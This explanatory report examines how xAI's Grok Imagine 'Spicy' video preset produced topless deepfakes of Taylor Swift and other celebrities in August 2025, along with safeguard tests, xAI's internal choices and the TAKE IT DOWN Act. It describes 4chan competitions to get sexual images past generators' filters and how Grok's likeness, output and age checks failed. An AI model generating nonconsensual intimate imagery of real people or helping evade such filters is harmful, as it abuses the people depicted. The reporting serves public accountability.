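# Grok Imagine's "Spicy" Mode and the Taylor Swift Deepfakes of August 2025

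## The 2024 Swift deepfakes, the launch of Grok Imagine and The Verge's test

In August 2025 Grok Imagine, the image and video generator of Elon Musk's company xAI, made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity in the text prompt. The reporter, Jess Weatherbed, had picked an animation setting called "Spicy", and described the result on 5 August in The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025).

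Clips like these are deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of a real person made or altered with AI. They are made with deep learning, in which, according to Quartz, an algorithm learns from examples to produce things that resemble them. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* describes two main ways to make a sexual deepfake, which are using software to "undress" a real photograph and generating an entirely new picture. Weatherbed's videos came from newly generated pictures, and she did not upload a photograph of Swift.

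A sexual or nude deepfake made or shared without the consent of the person it depicts is a form of what lawyers and campaigners call nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). The term also covers real photographs and recordings.

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and Grok Imagine is its tool for making still images from text and turning them into short videos. People can use Grok in its own app or on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was still Twitter. xAI took over X in March 2025, so by the time of Weatherbed's test one company owned both the generator and a network where users were posting its output.

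### The January 2024 images

Sexually explicit AI images of Swift had already gone viral on X on 24 January 2024. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024), also by Weatherbed, described one post from a verified user that drew more than 45 million views, about 24,000 reposts, and hundreds of thousands of likes and bookmarks. The post stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account. By then other accounts had posted copies of the images, and "Taylor Swift AI" was trending on X in some regions, which exposed more people to them.

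Other outlets reported different numbers. NBC New York reported 27 million views in 19 hours. The New York Times counted 47 million for a single image, and Cohen's *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread* repeated that figure for Reuters. Reporters may have checked the counter at different times or looked at different posts. Each figure covers one image or one account, so none is a total for the whole wave, and one person can account for several views. The reporting supports only a rough estimate of tens of millions of views for the most prominent post.

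Tracing the images took longer. NBC New York reported only that they carried the watermark of a website known for fake celebrity nudes. The technology site 404 Media, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, found the same images in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women, where members had posted them a day before they spread widely on X. Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, later found that the images started on the message board 4chan in early January and moved from there to Telegram and then to X. Users of the board had been holding daily competitions to get sexual images of famous women past the filters of commercial image generators, and Swift was not their most frequent target.

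These accounts are broadly consistent, since 404 Media found the images at a later point in the spread that Graphika described. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) still qualified the 4chan origin with "probably".

The program that made the pictures is a little less certain. Platformer named Microsoft Designer, a free text-to-image tool, without qualification. 404 Media's original report, in the passage that Platformer quotes, said only that a Microsoft generator was at least one of the tools used in the Telegram group, and the 4chan competitors were also trying OpenAI's DALL-E. Microsoft added protections to Designer after the reporting, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* describes. None of these reports connects Grok with the images, and X's role in January 2024 was distributing them.

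On Friday 26 January, X issued a statement, quoted in BBC News' *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift after explicit AI images*, that called posting non-consensual nudity "strictly prohibited" and declared a "zero-tolerance policy" towards it. X said its teams were removing every image they had identified and taking action against the accounts responsible. It then blocked searches for Swift's name, which by Sunday afternoon, Cohen reported, returned an error message. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, called the block a "temporary action" taken out of caution. BBC News could not establish when it had begun.

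According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), the block on searches for Swift hindered people looking for ordinary posts about her on the day of a football playoff she was expected to attend, and users soon found a way round it. X restored the searches on Tuesday 30 January, although the phrase "Taylor Swift AI" apparently still returned nothing. Benarroch promised the company would stay vigilant and remove any such content it found.

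### The launch of Grok Imagine

xAI announced Grok Imagine a year and a half later, on Monday 28 July 2025. At that point the wider public was supposed to wait. The official Grok account told people to take out a subscription and join a waitlist for early access in October, according to NBC News' *xAI teases Grok video generator*, while some employees and a few chosen influencers already had the tool.

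One of those employees, Mati Roy, wrote on X that "Grok Imagine videos have a spicy mode that can do nudity," and added in a reply to another post that the tool would make realistic videos of humans. Both posts were gone by the time PetaPixel published *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* a few days later. Burga (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos*, published by TIME on 30 July, that Musk had shared Roy's thread of sample videos.

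The problem was foreseeable from the two posts, and some people foresaw it. Six days before Weatherbed's report, Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a group that campaigns against pornography, told TIME that nobody had confirmed that the tool would not make pornographic content resembling a recognisable person.

October turned into the first week of August. Sources disagree about the exact day, and the likeliest reason is that xAI let subscribers in gradually:

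- On Sunday 3 August Musk was urging people on X to download the latest version of the Grok app. MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds* ties the feature's arrival for paying iPhone users to a post by Musk that day, and at least one user was already showing off a Spicy clip of an AI-generated model.
- Monday 4 August is the release date in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter from consumer groups to US law enforcement officials.
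- Tuesday 5 August is the date in Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025).

Unlike other sources, *Elon Musk makes Grok imagine free worldwide* (Nigam, 2025) dates the launch for paying users to 28 July. The error probably arose because the announcement came that day.

Access to Grok Imagine cost $30 a month through SuperGrok, xAI's own subscription, or $35 through X's Premium+ tier, according to Schwartz in *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*. Weatherbed wrote in an earlier report for The Verge, *xAI's new Grok image and video generator has a 'spicy' mode*, that the tool would not make a video directly from a text description. Users first had to generate a still image or choose one from their own gallery. They could then animate it into a clip of about six seconds, with sound, using one of four presets: Custom, Normal,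 Fun or Spicy.

The prompt determines the still image, and the preset then influences what happens to the person in it. The preset can therefore add nudity even if the user didn't mention it in the prompt.

Coverage that week did not make clear how far the Spicy preset would go. Schwartz wrote in TechRadar that filters prevented actual nudity. PetaPixel found that users had some trouble getting nude videos but did get them, and Weatherbed's launch report described clips on X that showed photorealistic naked women. Those clips show that the filters did not reliably stop nudity. Weatherbed also noted that The Verge had not yet been able to test whether Spicy would undress real women in uploaded pictures.

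Musk said users had generated more than 34 million images since Monday and that usage was "growing like wildfire". Many stories about the Swift clips repeat the figure, which comes from the company itself and is easy to misread. It covers images of every kind but no videos, including those made in Spicy mode, and Musk gave no breakdown of how many images were sexual or showed real people.

On 7 August, two days after The Verge published its test, xAI made Grok Imagine free in the Grok apps for iPhone and Android. Social Media Today specified that the offer was for users in the United States and for a limited time, while Hall's *xAI makes Grok Imagine video generator free for everyone* and the consumer groups' letter describe the tool as free to all. The narrower account seems right, since Nigam dates Musk's announcement of free worldwide access to Saturday 16 August. Around the time of the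 US offer, X added a "Make video with Grok" option to still images in its own app, so people no longer had to leave X to animate a picture.

### Weatherbed's test

Weatherbed lives in the UK and covers computing and internet culture for The Verge. She told BBC News, for its article *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, that she had opened a new Apple account and paid £30 for the subscription to run the test. The Verge's team chose Swift because of the deepfakes of her in January 2024. Weatherbed said the team assumed that if xAI had built in any protection for celebrities, Swift "would be first on the list".

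Swift was therefore a sensible choice for a first test. A likeness safeguard stops a generator from depicting an identifiable real person, and Musk's companies arguably had more reason to install one for Swift than for anyone else. If the tool had refused, The Verge would have learned little about other celebrities, since xAI might have singled Swift out. A failure was more informative, because if xAI hadn't protected Swift, it probably hadn't protected other celebrities either.

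Weatherbed typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", a reference to the California music festival, and Grok Imagine returned more than 30 still images. Several already showed Swift in revealing clothes, though Ars Technica's retelling implies that all of them did. Weatherbed opened one in which Swift wore a silver skirt and a halter top, tapped the button for making a video, and selected Spicy. The app asked for a year of birth and accepted the answer without proof. It then produced a clip in which Swift undressed and danced topless in front of a crowd.

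This was Weatherbed's first attempt with the video tool. She used a menu and did no jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a system's restrictions. This ease gives the report much of its force, because the 4chan users of 2024 had spent weeks looking for phrases that would get past the filters.

The Ars Technica headline said the tool made the clip "without being asked", which is only partly true. Weatherbed's prompt described a festival and contained nothing sexual, and she never told the tool to remove anyone's clothes. But she did choose Spicy over three other presets, and an xAI employee had publicly linked that preset with nudity a week earlier, so it is fair to say that she asked for something suggestive. She was open about this, telling BBC News that "all I did was select the 'spicy' option". Her test does support the narrower claim that a user could get a topless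 video of a named, real woman without writing a request for one.

Weatherbed animated other stills from the same feed with the same preset. In some of the clips Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes, but in several others she again removed most of her clothing. The Verge did not publish a tally of its attempts, so the share of clips in which she undressed is unknown. Typed requests for nude pictures, of Swift or anyone else, produced blank squares.

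Weatherbed wrote that most of the stills looked slightly off, but that the woman in them was still recognisable as Swift. The prompt had named Swift, so there is no doubt that the images were meant to depict her.

The Verge's findings rest on one reporter's account of one or a few sessions, and BBC News said it had been unable to verify them independently. They have some support from other sources. BBC News noted that the technology site Gizmodo had reported similarly explicit videos of other famous women, along with some that came back blurred or with a notice that the video had been moderated. The Consumer Federation of America and its partners tested the tool on 11 August, six days after The Verge's report, and found that it still made nude videos from images it had generated itself, which could be made to look like specific real people. Their letter does not report a test using Swift's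 likeness.

Ars Technica reported that the Grok chatbot had generated an admission that its design could lead to partly nude videos of celebrities. This should not count as confirmation, because the answer cited The Verge's article. It repeated Weatherbed's finding and is no evidence of how Grok Imagine works internally.

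## Which safeguards worked and which failed

Grok Imagine had safeguards in August 2025, and several worked when reporters tested them. The app could check a request at five points: the typed prompt, the still image, the choice of preset, the request for the user's age, and the finished video. Weatherbed's request got past all five. xAI did not disclose how the checks worked, so the tests show only inputs and outputs, and any account of the system's internals is inference.

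### From the prompt to the finished video

Companies can check a user's request with an input filter, or check the result with an output filter before the user sees it. One of these must have produced the blank squares that The Verge got when it asked for nudes, but it is unclear whether an input filter rejected Weatherbed's words or an output filter blanked the pictures afterwards.

Grok Imagine had other limits on still images. Ars Technica reported that Grok apparently would not make some changes to Swift's appearance, such as making her look overweight. Weatherbed wrote in her launch report that TechCrunch had run into some restrictions on celebrity pictures. But no check rejected Swift's name in a prompt about a music festival.

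The still that Weatherbed picked showed the singer clothed, so a nudity filter would have had no reason to stop it, and only a likeness safeguard could have. Real photos that users uploaded had more protection. The tool did not offer Spicy for them when the Consumer Federation of America and its partners tested it on 11 August. Mashable (2025) had also seen the Spicy option disappear for some types of image but did not specify which.

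The consumer groups found that the restriction on Spicy depended on where a picture came from, regardless of whom it showed. Going by their test, a user could not apply Spicy to an uploaded photo of Swift but could apply it to a newly generated picture that looked like her. Restricting uploads was not enough to protect real people, because Grok Imagine could also draw them by name. The groups added that xAI could lift the restriction on uploads at any time.

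In Weatherbed's tests, Grok Imagine made photorealistic pictures of children on request and still offered the Spicy option for them, but Spicy only ever added generic movement. She did not say how many tests she ran, and a handful can't establish that a safeguard always holds. Still, the option behaved differently depending on who was in the picture, so some part of the system must have responded to a person's apparent age, and nothing comparable responded to Swift's identity. The response to age may have come from a separate filter or from the way xAI trained the video model.

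Nudity entered at the video stage, after a harmless prompt and a clothed still had gone through. xAI may have overlooked this gap, or it may have deliberately set a looser limit for videos than for stills. A post by xAI's Mati Roy before the launch favours the second explanation, because Roy wrote specifically that Grok Imagine *videos* could include nudity.

An output filter probably checked at least some finished videos, because Mashable received clips that the tool had blurred and labelled "Moderated". xAI's later developer documentation, *Video Generation*, describes a similar sequence in which the system generates a first frame from the text, animates it, and returns the video with a moderation field. That page dates from November 2026 and covers newer models, so it doesn't establish what the app did in August 2025.

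### What "unprompted" leaves out

Some headlines made stronger claims than Ars Technica's. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) included the words "no prompt needed", and Firstpost's *Grok's at it again* (2025) included "without any prompts", although Weatherbed had typed a prompt and chosen Spicy. RAINN, a US organisation against sexual violence, calls "spicy" a euphemism, and most people who tapped the button presumably understood it as one.

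xAI could fairly reply that someone who selects Spicy wants something sexual. This weakens the charge that the tool undressed Swift out of nowhere, but it makes xAI's own part in the result larger. With typed requests, a company has to anticipate endless wordings, and it can blame a user who finds one that slips through. With a preset, the company decides in advance what the choice will do. Weatherbed asked for "spicy", and xAI's system turned that into removing Swift's clothes, a result close to what the text filter had refused her when she asked for it in words.

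The defence that a user didn't expect nudity works for Weatherbed's first clip, but hardly works for people who had read her article or had already seen what the preset did.

### The age screens

The app asked for Weatherbed's year of birth only once, and not when she downloaded it. She was in the UK, where stricter rules on age checks had just come into force. The app accepted a stated age without requiring proof.

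The consumer groups reported that on phones, a "Year Born" pop-up came with the year 2000 already selected, so a child who tapped through it would count as an adult of about 25. On the web version, they said, xAI had highlighted the button reading "I am 18 or over" and left "I am not over 18" in ordinary text. The groups argued that these designs nudged people towards the adult answer whatever their age.

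xAI knew that some of its users could be minors. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force since June, admitted people from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until they were 18, and warned that certain features could lead to "sexual situations". The terms urged parents to monitor what their teenagers did. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families and one of the signatories of the consumer groups' letter, tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17 and still rated its age verification as poor in January 2026.

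Better age checks would not have protected Swift. They keep children away from sexual material, but Weatherbed is an adult and would have passed a strict check too.

### What other reporters got

Mashable's tester found that Grok Imagine readily made sexually suggestive images and videos but stopped short of nudity, kissing or sexual acts. Weatherbed's clips for The Verge included nudity, but some showed Swift only swaying, so a tester who made only a few clips could easily have missed the nudity. Mashable called its findings first impressions and did not publish its prompts or say how many attempts it made.

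Reporters at the entertainment news site Deadline ran their test several hours after The Verge's article appeared, to see whether xAI had added any guardrails since then. In *"Spicy" Deepfakes of Stars Like Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson* (2025), they explained that they placed actors on a red carpet because it is a public setting where actors control how they look. They also picked some people who had spoken out against generative AI.

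*From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one prompt was "Scarlett Johansson walks the red carpet". The first still that Deadline tried to animate produced a "Video moderated" notice. InsideHook's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities* reports that other stills of Johansson passed moderation and produced clips that exposed her underwear. Deadline got similar videos of Nicole Kidman, Jenna Ortega and other actresses, though the likeness varied, while Timothée Chalamet and Nicolas Cage appeared shirtless.

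The same person in the same setting could be blocked once and allowed the next time. A filter that recognised Johansson would presumably have stopped every clip. The pattern fits a filter that blocked videos based on how explicit they were, but did so inconsistently, though a few attempts are weak evidence for that. A block also did little to stop a user, who could go back to the feed and choose another picture.

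Gizmodo's was the largest of these tests with a published count. According to Rocky (2025), in *Grok Imagine's image and video generation feature*, Gizmodo made about 24 videos of politicians, celebrities and technology executives. The tool blurred or withheld some. In the rest, nearly all the women were shown at least topless, while the men mostly just took off their shirts. Gizmodo's reporter, quoted in Firstpost, wrote that for men "there's nothing more scandalous than that." The women included Melania Trump and Martha Washington, and the men included Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos and Musk.

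Twenty-four videos is a small sample, and probably no more than about sixteen showed women, since the retellings name at least eight men. But Deadline's results suggest the same pattern, as does Rocky's own attempt with invented characters, in which the man tugged at his trousers and the woman exposed her chest.

Part of the difference may come from a single instruction in Spicy mode to have people take off their tops, which would produce nudity for women and an ordinary beach picture for men. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gizmodo also got a fully nude video of the writer Valerie Solanas and none of a man. The training data may have contained more sexual images of women, or xAI may have set different limits for the two sexes, but the tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

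Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told BBC News that content made "without prompting" showed the misogynistic bias of much AI technology. The Swift clip is poor evidence for this because Weatherbed chose the "Spicy" preset and did not report a test on men. Gizmodo's comparison supports McGlynn's point much better.

Decrypt, a technology news site, reported a restriction on Spicy videos of Swift on 6 August, the day after The Verge's article. The consumer groups' test five days later can't confirm or rule out that restriction, but it shows that the general route to Spicy videos was still open. If xAI did act on 6 August, it seems to have blocked only Spicy videos of Swift or of some group of well-known people.

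### xAI's rules and its rivals' filters

xAI's acceptable use policy, in force from January, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" (xAI, 2025). The policy listed this among illegal activities, alongside violating someone's privacy or right to publicity, and xAI could suspend or close the account of anyone who did it. The consumer terms also made users responsible for whatever the tool produced for them. Under these rules, a subscriber could commit a violation by naming a celebrity and picking an option from xAI's own menu.

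Whether a topless dance is pornographic is open to argument. Mashable's reporter thought Grok Imagine was exploiting this grey area between "sexual" and "pornographic". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI, and the policy that SpaceXSI (2026) put into force on 14 August 2026 narrows the grey area by adding a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" and on altering a real person's likeness to show them in a sexual context. This wording would clearly cover the Swift clips, but it is still a rule for users, which blocks nothing unless a filter or a moderator enforces it.

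Google and OpenAI had similar bans in August 2025, but they built some of them into their products. Mashable reported that OpenAI's tools refused image and video prompts that named public figures. In Mashable's tests, Google's video tools were especially sensitive to pictures that might contain a real person's likeness. OpenAI said it blocked sexual deepfakes in its video generator, Sora, and filtered and monitored uploads to prevent the most damaging abuse. Google's rules prohibited all sexually explicit output, which mostly avoids the problem of distinguishing permitted nudity from forbidden nudity.

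Mashable had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, which its parent company was suing at the time, as the article disclosed. But the comparison was informal, and Mashable acknowledged that users could often get round the rivals' protections. Participants in the 4chan competitions of 2024 had already done so with other companies' image generators. Rivals' filters were still imperfect in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED tried problematic prompts on several chatbots that year. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Google's Gemini rejected one request but eventually produced an image for another.

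An imperfect filter would have been enough in Weatherbed's case. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mashable there was "no technical reason" why xAI couldn't put guardrails on both input and output, as other companies had. The blank squares and moderated clips support his claim, since they show that xAI was already running filters of some kind.

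Ars Technica suggested that xAI could likely fix the problem with fine-tuning (training a finished model further on selected examples), but that Grok might not reliably distinguish an adult's lawful request for spicy content from an illegal one. That distinction is difficult when a user describes someone without naming them, or when an invented face resembles a real one. But Weatherbed's prompt began with "Taylor Swift", so checking it against a list of names before the app offered Spicy would have caught it.

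### Accident or design

McGlynn also told BBC News that the result was misogyny "by design" and that platforms like X had made "a deliberate choice" not to prevent it. This could mean that xAI wanted sexual videos of real women, or that it wanted a product that generated nudity and did too little to keep real women out of it.

Good evidence supports the second reading. Roy's post presented nudity in Spicy videos as a feature, rivals' filters showed what xAI could have done, and X had blocked searches for Swift's name only a year and a half earlier. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) also argues that Grok had fewer safeguards than other AI assistants from the start, and that its sexual deepfakes were not a sudden glitch. The first reading has much less support. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic likenesses and the tool did not offer Spicy for uploaded photos, which would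 be strange choices for a company that wanted such videos.

*Grok Imagine Reportedly Produces Nonconsensual Taylor Swift Deepfake Nudes Without Explicit Prompting*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists the intent as "Unintentional". This label should carry almost no weight in the dispute, because a program assigned it and the field records whether a risk is presented as an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. The same program filed the case under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which is an odd category for it.

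The most detailed evidence about xAI's decisions came out in early 2026, when The Washington Post published *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Using internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, they report that xAI loosened its controls on sexual material while Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular.

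In spring 2025 xAI asked the team that trained Grok's responses to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual content. Three people said xAI had originally told staff to skip such material when reviewing, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. Two people said this had changed by summer, and one who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Such labels help improve a model's output, so the change could have made Grok better at producing nudity. The reporting does not establish that this material went into Grok Imagine's video model.

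The same worker often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The estimate is based on one person's recollection of the requests that reached them, so it is not a success rate for Spicy.

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. Staff at X also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team also had to guard against dangers such as cyberweapons, so it must have had little time to spend on a video preset. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Mashable in August 2025 that xAI seemed to release its tools faster than other labs and that safety testing takes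 time.

Many of the Post's sources were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances against the company. The article also doesn't date the warnings about celebrities precisely enough to prove that managers received them before Grok Imagine's release. But the sources' accounts agree with one another and match how the tool behaved. The evidence suggests that xAI intended the nudity, had reason to expect that users would apply it to real people, and put little effort into preventing that. It is fair to call releasing the tool in that state a "deliberate choice", though none of the reporting shows a decision to permit videos of Swift in particular.

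xAI has offered little in reply. Musk had not publicly addressed the Swift clips by 7 August, The Star reported, and was encouraging people to share what they had made with the tool. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions.

Musk commented on Grok's safeguards in January 2026, after a later wave of sexual images. He said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes made Grok do something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. Weatherbed had not used any such hacking to get the Swift clips. Musk also said that in the US, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as an R-rated film does. If xAI already applied that standard in August 2025, then the toplessness in the Swift clips was allowed, and the failure was that the tool treated Swift as imaginary.

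## The reaction and what the law covered

Campaigners soon argued that the Swift clips were unlawful as well as harmful. In *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, an August 2025 statement, RAINN wrote that the preset let any user create nude images and "commit tech-enabled sexual abuse". It added that Grok apparently "didn't get the memo" about the Take It Down Act, a US federal law against publishing nonconsensual intimate images, which RAINN had helped to pass that May.

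RAINN correctly said that the Act makes sharing NCII, including deepfakes, a crime and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a request. But Weatherbed had described a tool making a clip, and neither rule applies to that. The 48-hour rule was also still nine months from taking effect. RAINN's statement works better as a plea to technology companies to respect the law's purpose. Megan Cutter, RAINN's chief of victim services, said roughly that when she urged every company to "honor this mandate".

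### The crime of publishing

President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

The text of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls AI-made NCII a "digital forgery". This means an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Publishing a digital forgery of an adult through an online service is a crime if all of these conditions hold:

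- The publisher acted knowingly.
- The person shown did not consent to the publication.
- The person shown had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting.
- The content is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. If the person shown is a minor, the maximum prison term rises to three years. In those cases, instead of proving the conditions on consent and harm, prosecutors must prove that the offender intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or had a sexual motive. Courts must also order restitution and make offenders give up any proceeds.

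A topless clip of Swift would probably meet the definition. The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 federal statute, which lists a woman's uncovered nipple as well as genitals. A summary by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, mentions only genitals, which makes the law look narrower than it is. But the lawyers and congressional staff it interviewed about Grok were right that clothing matters and that a picture of someone in a bikini may fall outside the Act. The clips in which Swift only swayed may also fall outside it, as may those from Deadline's test that showed an actress's underwear.

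A defendant could also argue that a Spicy clip doesn't look real enough. Weatherbed thought most of her stills of Swift looked slightly off. But the test is how a reasonable person would see the image "as a whole", so a few odd details might not be enough for that argument to succeed.

### A private clip and a posted one

A subscriber who makes a topless clip of Swift and keeps it on a phone has not committed the new crime, because the Act punishes people who "knowingly publish" an image and contains no offence of making one. Congress clearly had the difference in mind, since under the Act consent to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its publication. The removal duty doesn't apply either, because it covers only images published on a platform.

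However, someone who threatens to publish a digital forgery of an adult to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress faces up to 18 months in prison, even if the clip stays private.

If the subscriber posts the clip on X, the criminal part applies, and a prosecutor would have to prove the conditions above. Lack of consent would be easy to show in Swift's case. Proving harm might require evidence from Swift or people close to her, unless the poster had made it obvious that they wanted to hurt her. A journalist who published part of a clip to show what the tool could do might argue that it was a matter of public concern. The Act has no separate exception for journalism.

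Prosecutors would have more trouble charging the companies. A legal scholar writing in Ms. Magazine reads the criminal part of the Act as applying only to individuals who post, not to the platforms that distribute their posts. xAI could also argue that giving a clip only to the user who requested it is not publishing in the ordinary sense, since the Act doesn't define the word. A company that posted such images from its own account would be harder to exclude, because the offence applies to "any person".

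### The 48-hour removal duty

Once Swift, or someone she has authorised, sends X a valid request, X must remove the clip as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. The request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to find the clip, contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the clip is nonconsensual.

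A fan who sees the clip can't trigger the deadline for removal without Swift's authorisation. This matters because most people depicted in such clips don't have staff watching the internet for them. Victims don't need an account on the platform to request removal, according to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act.

A post can also spread widely within 48 hours. The most prominent post of January 2024 reached tens of millions of views in about 17 hours. If the Act had been in force, and Swift's lawyers had sent a request the minute the post appeared, X could have left it up for those 17 hours and still met the 48-hour deadline, though it might not have met the duty to act "as soon as possible".

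The rule on copies covers only identical ones. Generators make this limit more serious, because anyone with the same still image could run Spicy again and get a slightly different clip, which Swift would then need to report. The FTC suggests, but does not require, that platforms use hashing to recognise removed images when someone uploads them again. Hashing turns a file into a short digital fingerprint, but ordinary hashing would not recognise a newly generated clip.

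### Is Grok a covered platform?

The Act's removal duty applies only to "covered platforms". These are websites, apps and online services that are open to the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or publish, host or make available NCII in the regular course of business. X clearly fits the first description.

The Grok app is harder to classify. Someone who makes and saves a video with it is using a tool, and it would be a stretch to call that tool primarily a forum. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, think coverage depends on the individual service rather than the company's main business, but they say it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". On their reading, the "Make video with Grok" option inside X might count as part of X, while the separate Grok app might not be covered, even though xAI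 owned both.

The FTC has since indicated that the law may cover at least some generators. On 20 May 2026 it warned companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. In the template for these letters, the FTC (2026) wrote that its staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was a covered platform. It quoted both parts of the definition without specifying which applied, and noted that the letter was not a formal determination.

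The second part of the definition fits a nudify site better than Grok. A nudify site exists to make NCII, whereas xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses and Grok Imagine had many other uses. But xAI sold access to a preset that produced nudity, and the tool applied it to real people in several reporters' tests. The FTC could argue that this was part of xAI's regular business. As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on the question.

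A ruling that Grok is covered would require xAI to offer a way to report images published on its service and to remove them on request. This would give victims limited protection, because xAI would not have to stop Grok from making such images, and people can't report a clip on a stranger's phone that they don't know exists. Ars Technica wrote in August 2025 that xAI could face legal consequences under the Act if it did not correct Grok's outputs. That is possible if users publish those outputs and xAI ignores requests to remove them, but the Act does not require a company to correct its model.

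### Enforcement since May 2026

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. Shortly before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent reminders to 15 large platforms, including X, Meta, TikTok and Reddit. The FTC also announced that it had warned 12 nudify companies that appeared to have no process for removal requests. These companies could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The template for the warning letters asked each company to contact the agency within 48 hours.

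The FTC also opened a website where victims can report a platform that has left an image up. When enforcement began, the FTC explained that they can also report a platform that offers no way to request removal. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC was still encouraging people to file complaints in September.

The FTC's known actions to enforce the removal duty up to early December 2026 are letters, guidance and a complaints site. No FTC lawsuit under this part of the Act is known. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (June 2026), by the law firm Orrick, described enforcement as "in full swing", which seems too strong for the removal duty. The letters may have persuaded some companies to comply, but there are no public figures on how many did.

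Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act more. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation reported a first conviction in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. In July 2026, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* described a flurry of federal cases and relayed another report's concerns about some of them. The criminal part was written to convict people who publish nonconsensual intimate images, and it doesn't settle what a company owes the people its generator depicts.

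### The request of 14 August 2025

Consumer groups had tried to answer that question with other laws. On 14 August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other organisations asked for an investigation of xAI. They sent the request to the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, the 93 US Attorneys' Offices and the FTC, according to the federation's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool* (2025). The signatories included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

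In their letter, the Consumer Federation of America and its partners relied first on state laws against AI-made NCII, which they counted in 38 states, and did not cite the Take It Down Act. They alleged that xAI was "knowingly facilitating" the creation, distribution and hosting of illegal material. This claim is difficult to assess because they did not discuss any of the state laws in detail. A state law that punishes people for sharing an image would have the same gap as the federal one, and xAI could deny that it knew about any particular clip.

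The groups' consumer-protection claims avoid some of these problems. US federal and state laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and a regulator can apply them to a product's design before a user posts anything. The groups argued that generating non-consensual intimate imagery could itself be an unfair practice, as could training a model on people's photos without their consent and using age screens that steered users towards the adult answer.

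The FTC has some precedent for the first of these arguments. In its 2026 warning letters, it cited a 2018 case, *FTC v. Emp Media*, in which it alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without consent broke consumer law, and it added that such images can include ones made with AI. But that case, too, was about disclosure, so the FTC would have to extend the argument to cover a company that makes an image for a single user. The claim about training data also has a factual weakness, because xAI does not disclose what it trained on and the groups could say only that the data "likely" contained many real photos.

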